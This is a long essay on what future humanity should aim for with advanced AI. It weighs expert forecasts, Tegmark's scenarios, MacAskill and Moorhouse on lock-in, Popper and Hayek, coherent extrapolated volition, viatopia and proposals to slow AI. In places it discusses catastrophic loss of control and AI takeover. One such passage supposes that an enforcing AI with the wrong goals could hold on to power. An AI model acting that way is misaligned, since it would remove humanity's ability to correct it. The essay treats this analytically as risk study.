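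The list also barely covers futures that are comfortable but far worse than they could have been. Their inhabitants might notice nothing wrong. A rich, peaceful society might use AI systems that suffer, as slaveholding societies lived well off the work of people whose suffering they ignored. Or humanity might stay on one planet when it could have filled many others with good lives. Someone who cares only about people who do exist may see almost no loss in that, but the loss may be nearly total for someone who also counts every life that could have been lived.

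### Health and abundance

The most detailed optimistic account of the near future is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. In biology and medicine, he expects them to achieve in five to ten years what human researchers would have done in 50 to 100. That could mean preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

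Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that having more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He accepts that experiments take time and that clinical trials are slow, but he thinks trials are slow partly because most drugs have small effects, and a drug that works very well is quicker to test.

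Experts expect much less, even from very capable AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and others, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the panel's June and July 2026 forecasts for a world where AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and one where it progresses slowly.

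| | Recent figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| US life expectancy | 79 years (2023) | 85 years in 2100 | 95 years in 2100 |

In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Yet the median expert expects American life expectancy to rise by only 16 years between 2023 and 2100, compared with 13 years in the previous 77. This forecast does not suggest a century of medical progress in a decade, though adding years may get harder as people live longer.

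The forecasters were especially doubtful that new treatments alone would do much about tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that useful inventions spread slowly. Amodei's prediction is more convincing about what laboratories might discover than about how soon everyone would benefit.

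If Amodei is right, much of the benefit might also come before AI far surpasses the best human experts. People would then give up less under a gatekeeper than it first appears. But the gatekeeper would have to decide whether millions of fast, cooperating, genius-level AIs already counted as a superintelligence.

The economic forecasts are similarly modest. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in recent decades. For developing economies the forecast is close to 6%, hardly faster than they grew in the 2000s. Some forecasters feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off a traditional route out of poverty. In Amodei's "dream scenario", developing countries grow by 20% a year, while the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that growth there will reach even 11% in 2050.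 Amodei is less confident about growth and inequality than about medicine.

### Freedom

More capable AI will not necessarily give people more freedom. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect it to advance democracy and peace as it does health. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. Tegmark criticised this plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), arguing that a race for such a lead would probably end with AI that nobody could control.

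In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the panel gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more such cases pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

A good outcome would also have to let people change their minds. The benevolent dictator offers each person an enormous choice of ways to live, but this freedom is limited to small matters because humanity as a whole has no say in the rules.

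### Something worth doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. They would lose the need not only for paid work but also for activities such as raising children and keeping fit, since a robot might be a better parent and a pill might do everything that exercise does. Almost any effort would then lose its practical purpose, a condition Bostrom calls "deep redundancy".

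Bostrom answers that a great deal of value could remain. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and he thinks many philosophers underrate its importance. They could appreciate beauty, understand difficult ideas and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt goals that require their own effort, such as climbing a mountain without help. Some purposes would come from traditions and relationships, such as honouring one's ancestors, which a machine can't do in a person's place if it matters that the person does it.

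Tegmark had already described the main worry about such a life, which is that many people under the benevolent dictator find their lives pleasant but meaningless. People can invent challenges, but everyone knows these are only entertainment, and there is no point in doing science because the AI already has the answers. In a Julian Barnes story that Tegmark cites, a man in a heaven that grants every wish eventually asks to stop existing.

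Chess offers some reassurance, since people still devote years to it even though a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Amodei similarly argues that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. But today's chess players also have jobs, families or friends that depend on them, and nobody has lived in a society where nothing depends on anyone's effort.

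Technology could also change how people feel about having nothing worth doing. Bostrom distinguishes the feeling of boredom, which a drug might remove, from a life that is in fact dull. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point in 1974 with an imaginary machine that could provide any experience. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. If he is right, engineered happiness cannot make up for the lack of anything worth doing. Someone who thinks only experience matters would disagree, and would object less to a future in which people are kept like animals in a very pleasant zoo.

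The experts don't expect AI to make people much happier. On a scale from 0 to 10, average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances. Some forecasters mentioned a "crisis in human purpose", and others doubted that people would share the new wealth widely. The scale may also miss real gains, because people rate their lives against the best life they can imagine, and that imagined life may improve as technology does.

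In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 68% of experts, 67% of the public, and 51% of superforecasters expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Relationships are among the sources of purpose that Bostrom expects to survive, so losing them would leave people with fewer.

### Which future people say they want

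The Future of Life Institute asked visitors to its website which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives results from the first 14,866 people to respond. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, the egalitarian utopia was the most popular, but the guide gives no figures.

A large number of responses does not make them representative. Respondents chose to take the survey, which accompanied a book about AI, so they were probably much more interested in the subject than most people. Self-selection can greatly affect results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported that the typical member of an audience at Harvard put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad at around 50%, compared with 5% in an earlier survey of AI researchers. The wording and date also differed,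 so the gap can't be attributed entirely to who chose to attend.

The descriptions may have influenced people's choices too. Names such as "utopia" and "1984" are loaded, and the survey page links to Conn's one-line summaries, which leave out most of the drawbacks. The reversion summary mentions a society "in the style of the Amish", but not the engineered pandemic that kills nearly everyone in Tegmark's version.

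A person's favourite outcome also doesn't show what risks they would take to get it. Someone might prefer the egalitarian utopia but choose a gatekeeper if trying for the utopia carried a one-in-five chance of conquerors. A more useful survey would describe the drawbacks of each outcome, sample the whole population and ask people to choose between gambles like this one.

### How likely experts think the best and worst outcomes are

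In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, published in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 2,778 researchers about a future in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that the long-run result would be extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. In 2016 the medians were 20% and 5%.

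The views of optimists and pessimists overlapped. Of the 68% of researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that some require respondents to assume machines will surpass people. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions about such outcomes produced similar answers, with medians of 5% or 10%.

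That reply shows that the result doesn't depend on one wording, but all four questions could share the bias that Dietterich sees. Wording did affect other answers. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but when they were asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. Those questions are so similar that a gap of about 70 years suggests many respondents did not have settled views.

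Other groups give very different probabilities for bad outcomes:

| Group and date | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
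| 59 attendees at a summit on existential security, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The rows of the table measure different outcomes. The expert panel would count a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity as a catastrophe but not as extinction, while a peaceful but permanent loss of control would count only in the last row. The high figure in that row partly reflects who attended. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* points out that people who think human-level AI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety.

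*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models one of the questions from the 2023 survey. Their answers aren't an independent opinion, because the models learned from human writing and may largely repeat what people have published.

People could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that over half of the respondents put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the highest level they would accept.

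Forecasts of good outcomes also vary by group. In spring 2026, 58% of the expert panel and 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

The panel's forecasts also suggest that faster progress would make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. The panel expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow, but it considers an AI catastrophe by then five times as likely.

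## The argument that a society must say what future it wants

Tegmark thinks people should ask what they want to happen after an intelligence explosion, rather than what will happen, which is the focus of surveys and forecasts. If a technologically superior alien civilisation were about to land, people could only wonder what would happen, but they can influence the outcome of AI because they are building it themselves. He warns that "if we don't know what we want, we're unlikely to get it", and he wrote his twelve scenarios to help readers decide.

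The warning sounds like common sense, but it isn't obviously true. Nobody described the modern world in advance, and most people would still prefer it to the world of 1800. Whether AI is different depends on assumptions that Tegmark leaves partly unstated. His argument can be set out like this:

1. The outcome is not fixed in advance.
2. Powerful AI amplifies whatever aims steer it.
3. Forces that operate when nobody chooses, such as competition and drift, do not reliably lead to good futures.
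4. People cannot undo some of the early choices.
5. Therefore, a society that does not say what future it wants is unlikely to get it.

Tegmark writes about knowing what we want, not saying it. Knowing may be enough for one person, but the members of a society also have to tell one another what they want, and the people who train AI have to turn the answer into something that can guide a machine.

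### An open outcome and a powerful amplifier

Most people would accept that governments and companies have some choice about which AI systems to build and how to use them. But even Tegmark thought in 2017 that part of the outcome was fixed. PRI (2017) reports that he believed technology could not be stopped, and that people should instead try to make their wisdom grow faster than technology's power.

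However, only a few companies build the most powerful AI, so most people have about as little control over the arrival of a new model as they would over the arrival of an alien spaceship. Even the head of a leading company may believe that a rival would go ahead if their own company stopped. Humanity as a whole could therefore influence the outcome even though no single person or company can do much to change it. A shared statement of aims would help people act together, but agreeing on one would be harder than Tegmark's use of "we" suggests.

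The amplification premise explains why vague aims might matter more in future than they do now. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with different ideas of a good life currently agree on many practical matters. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both favour curing diseases. With much more powerful technology, the first might create beings that feel constant bliss and want almost nothing, an outcome the second might consider nearly worthless.

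MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. If their directions differ by only five degrees, the gap between them is less than a metre after ten metres and almost nine miles after 100 miles.

Even a clearly stated aim will guide AI only if alignment works. AI also won't necessarily amplify one aim more than others. If many AI systems serve people who want different things, the result will depend on how those people compete and bargain.

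### What happens when nobody chooses

Competition could reward the wrong qualities. Forethought gives the example of countries that grow faster by taking shortcuts on safety, which leads careful countries to lower their own standards to keep up. Blackmail could also favour ruthless groups, because a group that cares about many lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would work in a similar way. These pressures could determine the future even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view.

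But unplanned processes can also produce good results. Forethought grants that competition has been a major force for progress, since it lowers prices and helps true and useful ideas spread. Such processes can even hit very small targets. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes would produce an animal with working wings, yet flight evolved more than once.

Some pressures might also favour generosity. Each extra luxury adds less to a person's life, so someone with an enormous fortune and even a weak wish to do good might spend most of it on others. People who care about future generations may save more, which would gradually increase their share of the world's wealth.

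MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will be enough. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year. New technology would also give them more to buy for themselves, such as another thousand years of blissful life. And those who save for future generations may be wrong about what is good for those generations.

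History therefore gives no simple rule about what happens by default. Much depends on how narrow the range of good futures is. Two essays in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025) discuss that question and whether people will aim for a good future.

### How narrow the target might be

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, defines a "eutopia" as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half that value. They argue that few futures would be even mostly great unless people made a serious effort to bring about whatever is best.

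In a thought experiment called common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Even this world could contain a serious moral mistake that its inhabitants didn't notice. They might treat digital minds unjustly, or give them so many votes that humans lost control. They might also be wrong about what makes a life go well, or about how many people there should be.

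Often no option is safe according to every moral view. For example, some environmentalists would want people to leave other star systems untouched, while people who value every additional happy life might see this as wasting nearly everything humanity could achieve.

If a good future depends on getting many such matters right at once, near misses lose most of the value. Suppose there are ten independent matters, each with a 70% chance of going right. The chance that all ten go right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Deliberate effort could greatly improve these odds, since raising each chance to 90% would raise the chance of getting all ten right to about 35%.

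Moorhouse and MacAskill use a less extreme model, in which a future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five factors and its value is the product of those scores. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value is only about 0.03. A future that is better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034.

An obvious objection is that value may add up instead of multiplying. The ten matters give very different results under different assumptions:

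| Effect of each matter that goes wrong | Average share of the best possible value | Chance of achieving at least half of it |
|---|---|---|
| All value is lost | 3% | 3% |
| The remaining value halves | 20% | 15% |
| A tenth of the best possible value is lost | 70% | 95% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that severe depression can spoil a life that is otherwise going very well. But a city's good hospitals are still valuable even if its museums are bad. Likewise, it seems likely that some mistakes would ruin a future and others would only make it worse.

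The result also depends on the assumption that the ten matters are independent. If a single cause, such as whether a society listens to its critics, decided all ten, they would all go right 70% of the time. A reliable way of finding mistakes could therefore be worth more than the correct answer to any one question.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that nearly best futures can be rare even if each settled region of space adds its own value. A civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would miss nearly all the possible value, because it could affect about 20 billion galaxies. To come close to the best future, it would also have to use those galaxies in nearly the best way, since the best uses may be far better than typical ones.

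Some people avoid this conclusion by holding that there is a limit to how good the world can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a limit makes the target broad only under special conditions. The limit must be fairly low and apply only to the difference humanity makes. Good and bad things must also be weighed against each other before the limit applies. If they count separately, one star system full of suffering could keep a future with 10²² stars from being mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the view that meets all these conditions implausible, because it implies that a tiny change in the balance between vast amounts of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia.

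Much of this depends on how they measure value. By their definition, a future has less than half the value of the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than that future for certain. They acknowledge that their conclusion is unintuitive, because it implies that many wonderful futures would be worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks a guaranteed common-sense utopia would be better than such gambles has a good reason to reject the narrow target.

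Missing the best future is also very different from ending up in a bad one. Moorhouse himself says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a world with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than ours, and that all its joy and freedom would be real. *No Easy Eutopia* is therefore good evidence for Tegmark's premise only if people want something close to the best. If they would be satisfied with common-sense utopia, the main dangers are more familiar, such as reckless competition and the seizure of power.

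People could have a good chance of hitting even a narrow target if they deliberately aim at it. In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10%, according to *Convergence and Compromise*. These are personal judgments, and the changes show how sensitive they are to new arguments.

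### Lock-in and its doubters

If people could always correct their mistakes, they could start without a clear aim and improve things later. The argument therefore depends on some choices being irreversible, which usually means some kind of lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Society could keep changing after a lock-in. For example, a country that came to dominate the world might change its government many times, but its rise could still affect everything that followed.

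AI could make this possible where older technology could not. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, puts the AI in charge of automated police and armies, and stores copies of it in many places. If later versions seem to drift, officials can load the original and consult it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

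Values have also changed because rulers die and children disagree with their parents. Much longer lives would remove the first cause, and technology for choosing the next generation's preferences could remove the second. A dictator might then not need secret police, because the population would sincerely support the regime.

Rulers would not need to achieve all this at once. MacAskill describes a government that makes itself secure for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each period, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the government's chance of lasting forever would be about 81%.

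Doubters reply that the effects of people's actions "wash out" over time, because civilisation has always been in flux and many rulers who wanted to control the distant future failed. MacAskill answers that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

That shows that lock-in is possible, not that it is likely. The technologies MacAskill describes do not exist yet, and the enforcing AI would have to keep its goals through many updates, when nobody can reliably align even one generation of models. Restoring the AI's original version would correct later drift but not a mistake in the original. These problems are a good reason to doubt that rulers could preserve exactly the values they chose. They are a weaker reason to doubt lock-in itself, since an AI with the wrong goals might hold on to power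 just as well.

MacAskill is not confident either. He expects about a third of the variation in how valuable the future might be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. When a reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* doubted that anyone's actions could matter for millions of years, Moorhouse agreed that such lasting influence was uncertain but said the same choices could matter enormously within our lifetimes. Tegmark's argument depends only on that shorter-term importance. Extinction is irreversible, and even a dictatorship that fell after eighty years would last for the rest of many people's lives.

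### The case against planning the future

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument against designing an ideal society. He thought reformers should look for the worst evils of their day and try to remove them one at a time. People find it easier to agree that hunger or war is bad than to agree on what a perfect society would be like. They also learn more from small reforms, because when one fails, they can usually see why and reverse it. Rebuilding a whole society changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result.

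Popper also thought that such a plan would probably lead to dictatorship. Its leaders would need great power for a long time, and they would be tempted to treat complaints as obstacles. The next generation might then prefer a different ideal, and the sacrifices would have been for nothing.

Tegmark's case against trial and error is also a reply to Popper. People invented the fire extinguisher after they had fire, and the seat belt after many deaths in cars. But Tegmark told PRI that learning from mistakes is "a terrible strategy" with superhuman AI. In a transcript published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), which he helped to found, he says the whole idea behind the institute is to get such things right the first time.

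Popper's method of trial and error fails when people cannot reverse an error, which is a strong objection where one mistake could kill everyone. But a detailed plan could also contain such a mistake, so the objection counts against detailed plans too. It is a reason to keep errors reversible wherever possible rather than to trust a plan.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that planners can never have the knowledge they need. Much of it consists of facts about particular times and places, which are scattered among millions of people and which no central office could collect in full. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

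A superintelligence could collect far more of the relevant knowledge than any office could in 1945, but some of that knowledge doesn't exist until people try things. Nobody knows whether they would enjoy living to 150, or what they would do with the extra years, so even a perfect survey of today's wishes would be a poor guide to a world that no one has experienced.

Past progress seems to support Hayek and Popper. Neither the Industrial Revolution nor modern science followed a blueprint. When people did state a goal and achieve it, the goal was often narrow, as with the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox.

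MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons not to rely on this record. People judge past progress by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. Liberal values may also have spread partly because they suited industrial economies, which need human workers. An economy run by AI might not need them. Oppressed groups won many of their rights by protesting and going on strike. Animals can't do that, and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Companies could design digital minds that never complain, however badly people treat them.

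The most serious danger of stating a goal is that a wrong goal could become permanent. Forethought points out that since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies that accepted practices such as slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments. Often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. If Europeans in 1700 had written down their ideal society and built machines to enforce it, they would probably have preserved many of these injustices. Our own generation probably has similar blind spots too.

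### Leaving the question to superintelligence

If people are likely to get the answer wrong, perhaps they should leave the question to something wiser. In *Superintelligence*, which MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, Bostrom compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can only just do philosophy. On this view, alignment is the only urgent task, because aligned superintelligence can work out the rest and no other plan will matter if alignment fails.

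*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the earlier paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse, partly accepts this. Spending a fortune on searching for drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much better. But some decisions will have to be made before superintelligence arrives. For example, a small group might use weaker AI to take over a country or a company. If it succeeded, it would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use that system to restore the balance of power.

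Other opportunities will close before superintelligence arrives. Treaties can take years to negotiate. Political leaders usually hold office for years, so voters or boards may choose the people in charge at the crucial time long before it comes. The rules countries adopt now for autonomous weapons could also affect how many drones they build later.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of ending up with all the world's power and resources. It should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because with so much wealth available, the first fifth would bring most of the benefits. Its rivals have similar reasons to agree. Once one country has won, it no longer has any reason to share.

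Deferring also works only if people ask for moral advice and follow it. Politicians tend to choose advisers who already agree with them, and they could choose AI advisers the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that this problem arises whether or not there are objective moral truths. Such truths may seem so strange that people refuse to act on them, and if there are none, advisers who start from different people's values may never agree. Superintelligence could settle many factual disputes and point out errors in reasoning, but someone would still have to decide which adviser to trust.

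A society could still take the more modest step of postponing decisions that can wait. Countries could, for example, agree not to send probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that they would have better advice before anyone claimed other stars. But that agreement would itself be a choice about the future, and countries would have to make it in time and find a way to enforce it.

### Three meanings of "saying what we want"

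Tegmark's claim is weakest if it means that a society must specify an end state. Popper's and Hayek's objections both apply to such a plan, which could also make today's mistakes permanent. People also disagree too deeply about the future for a society to choose a single end state without overruling some of them. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who would welcome very different successors.

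A society may not have to choose between visions of the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had the other galaxies, both could get almost everything they wanted. They would need rules for making and keeping such a bargain, but they wouldn't need to agree on what an ideal world is.

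A society could instead name only what it wants to avoid, which is close to Popper's advice. People with very different values can agree that extinction or a permanent dictatorship would be terrible, and a list of such outcomes could deal with many of the irreversible dangers. But competition would still shape everything the list left out, and some questions have no neutral option. For example, if nobody decides whether digital minds have rights, their owners will in effect decide.

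The third possibility is to agree on a process for making and correcting decisions. MacAskill favours something like this, according to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. Such a process largely avoids Popper's objection, because it lets people reverse mistakes, and Hayek's, because it can draw on what many different people know and learn. It also reduces the danger of a wrong goal, because people don't have to choose the right one at the start.

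No process is neutral, though, because someone has to decide who takes part. Forethought notes that a rule of one vote per copy of an AI would give most of the power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. A process can also protect an injustice. The American constitution of 1787 had an amendment procedure, but it ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Congress banned the imports as soon as it could, but it took a civil war to end slavery.

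The case for a process withstands the objections best, but only with a short list of things to avoid, because no procedure can correct a mistake after everyone is dead or a ruler has abolished the procedure. Tegmark's claim is therefore much more convincing if it means that people must agree on what nobody may do, and on how to make irreversible decisions, before a company or government makes those decisions for them. It is too strong if it means that people must describe the world they hope to live in.

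## Ways to choose a future and to gain time for choosing

Before people can make irreversible decisions together, they have to settle who decides, when, how binding the decision is, and whether anyone can revise it. Proposed answers range from a superintelligence that works out what humanity wants to a vote among a thousand Americans. Most would take longer than an intelligence explosion might allow, so some people propose slowing AI development first.

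### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should predict what people would want if they were wiser, then act on it. People sometimes ask for something that won't get them what they want. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

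For harder questions, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI would disregard his wish to kill, because Fred would reject it if he were the person he wishes to be. The AI would also predict how people would change by living and arguing with one another, since nobody forms their values alone.

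It would then look for agreement among the predicted wishes of everyone alive. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if a wish's weight were the number of people who held it times its strength, the 10% would win if their wish were more than six times as strong.

Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

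The best-known objection is that people's values may not converge, which LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the main problems. Two people could know all the facts, reason perfectly and still disagree about whether a larger population of happy people is better than a smaller one. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should act where people's wishes agree, leave options open where they don't, and shut down safely if it can't predict those wishes at all. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still requires that most people's predicted wishes agree.

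This makes the proposal safer but may leave the AI with little to do. If people's wishes agreed only about avoiding disasters, the superintelligence would only enforce a short list of prohibitions.

The programmers would also have more influence than the proposal suggests. The AI could replace their initial version with whatever people would prefer, but Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final systems, each the best by its own standards. He also changed part of the plan within two days of writing it, because he worried that requiring broad agreement would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to improve.

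One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and either approves it or stops the AI. Yudkowsky is unsure about this because a veto meant to prevent disaster could also prevent moral progress. Someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have vetoed it, since interracial marriage would have shocked even most abolitionists.

Nobody knows how to build such a system. Arbital recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals, and no developer is close to that. The system also can't guide the decisions that people have to make before it exists.

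### The long reflection and viatopia

The long reflection, an idea from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, leaves the choice to people. As Ord describes it in *The Precipice* (2020), humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It would then debate what kind of future is best, for centuries if necessary, before doing anything irreversible.

Critics object that nobody could prevent irreversible change for that long. Robin Hanson argued in a 2021 blog post that many small choices add up to changes too hard to reverse, so preventing such changes would take a very powerful world government. Such a government would itself be a likely source of lock-in, and it could stay in power by declaring that the debate wasn't finished.

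Supporters can reply that only a few decisions have to wait, such as who may settle other star systems, and that a narrow delay is much easier to enforce than a general freeze. But people's values would keep changing during the debate, partly under the influence of AI.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) argues that a society can prepare to choose well without knowing its final goal, just as a teenager can get a good education without knowing what to do in life.

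MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which people want whatever their other goals are. The equivalents for a society might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. These arrangements would need to be hard for anyone to overturn.

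MacAskill thinks Popper's method of fixing one evil at a time is inadequate for many huge problems at once. The method gives no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. MacAskill's list doesn't settle this choice either, since it includes both technological capability and a low risk of catastrophe. Stability can also conflict with keeping options open.

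MacAskill calls the list provisional and has not yet said which institutions would put it into practice. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he thinks the best argument against this whole approach is that people may not be able to do much to improve the long-term future.

### Asking the public about a model's values

Developers have already tried a much smaller version of collective choice. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's proposals and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. Software sorted the voters into two groups by opinion, but the groups agreed on most statements.

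The organisers dropped statements without broad support, merged similar ones and turned the rest into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas were also in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

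Anthropic treated the public's constitution as advice and did not adopt it for its products. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about respecting the needs of people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3.

The exercise shows that ordinary people can produce principles that work in training. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree on humanity's future, because most people care less about how a chatbot behaves than about who should hold power. It also left out everyone outside the United States, or about 96% of humanity.

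| Proposal | Who decides | When | How binding | Can people revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A superintelligence, from its predictions of everyone's wishes | After developers solve alignment | Very, because the AI acts on the result | Only if the AI predicts that they would want to |
| Long reflection | Humanity, through debate | After survival is secure | Only the delay binds people at first | Yes, until they act on the conclusion |
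| Viatopia | Not yet specified | During and after the arrival of superintelligence | It protects the conditions for choosing, not a final goal | Yes, that is its purpose |
| Public input on a model's values | The developer, with advice from a sample of the public | Before training a model | As much as the developer wants | Yes, in the next model |

### Proposals to slow the pace

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the first-day list of signatories has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

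Frontier AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted the option of a pause but did not call for one. They wanted that option because competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and there is no way to slow down together.

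Governments can already delay individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a company can keep using a model for its own research before releasing it, so delaying releases does little to slow recursive self-improvement.

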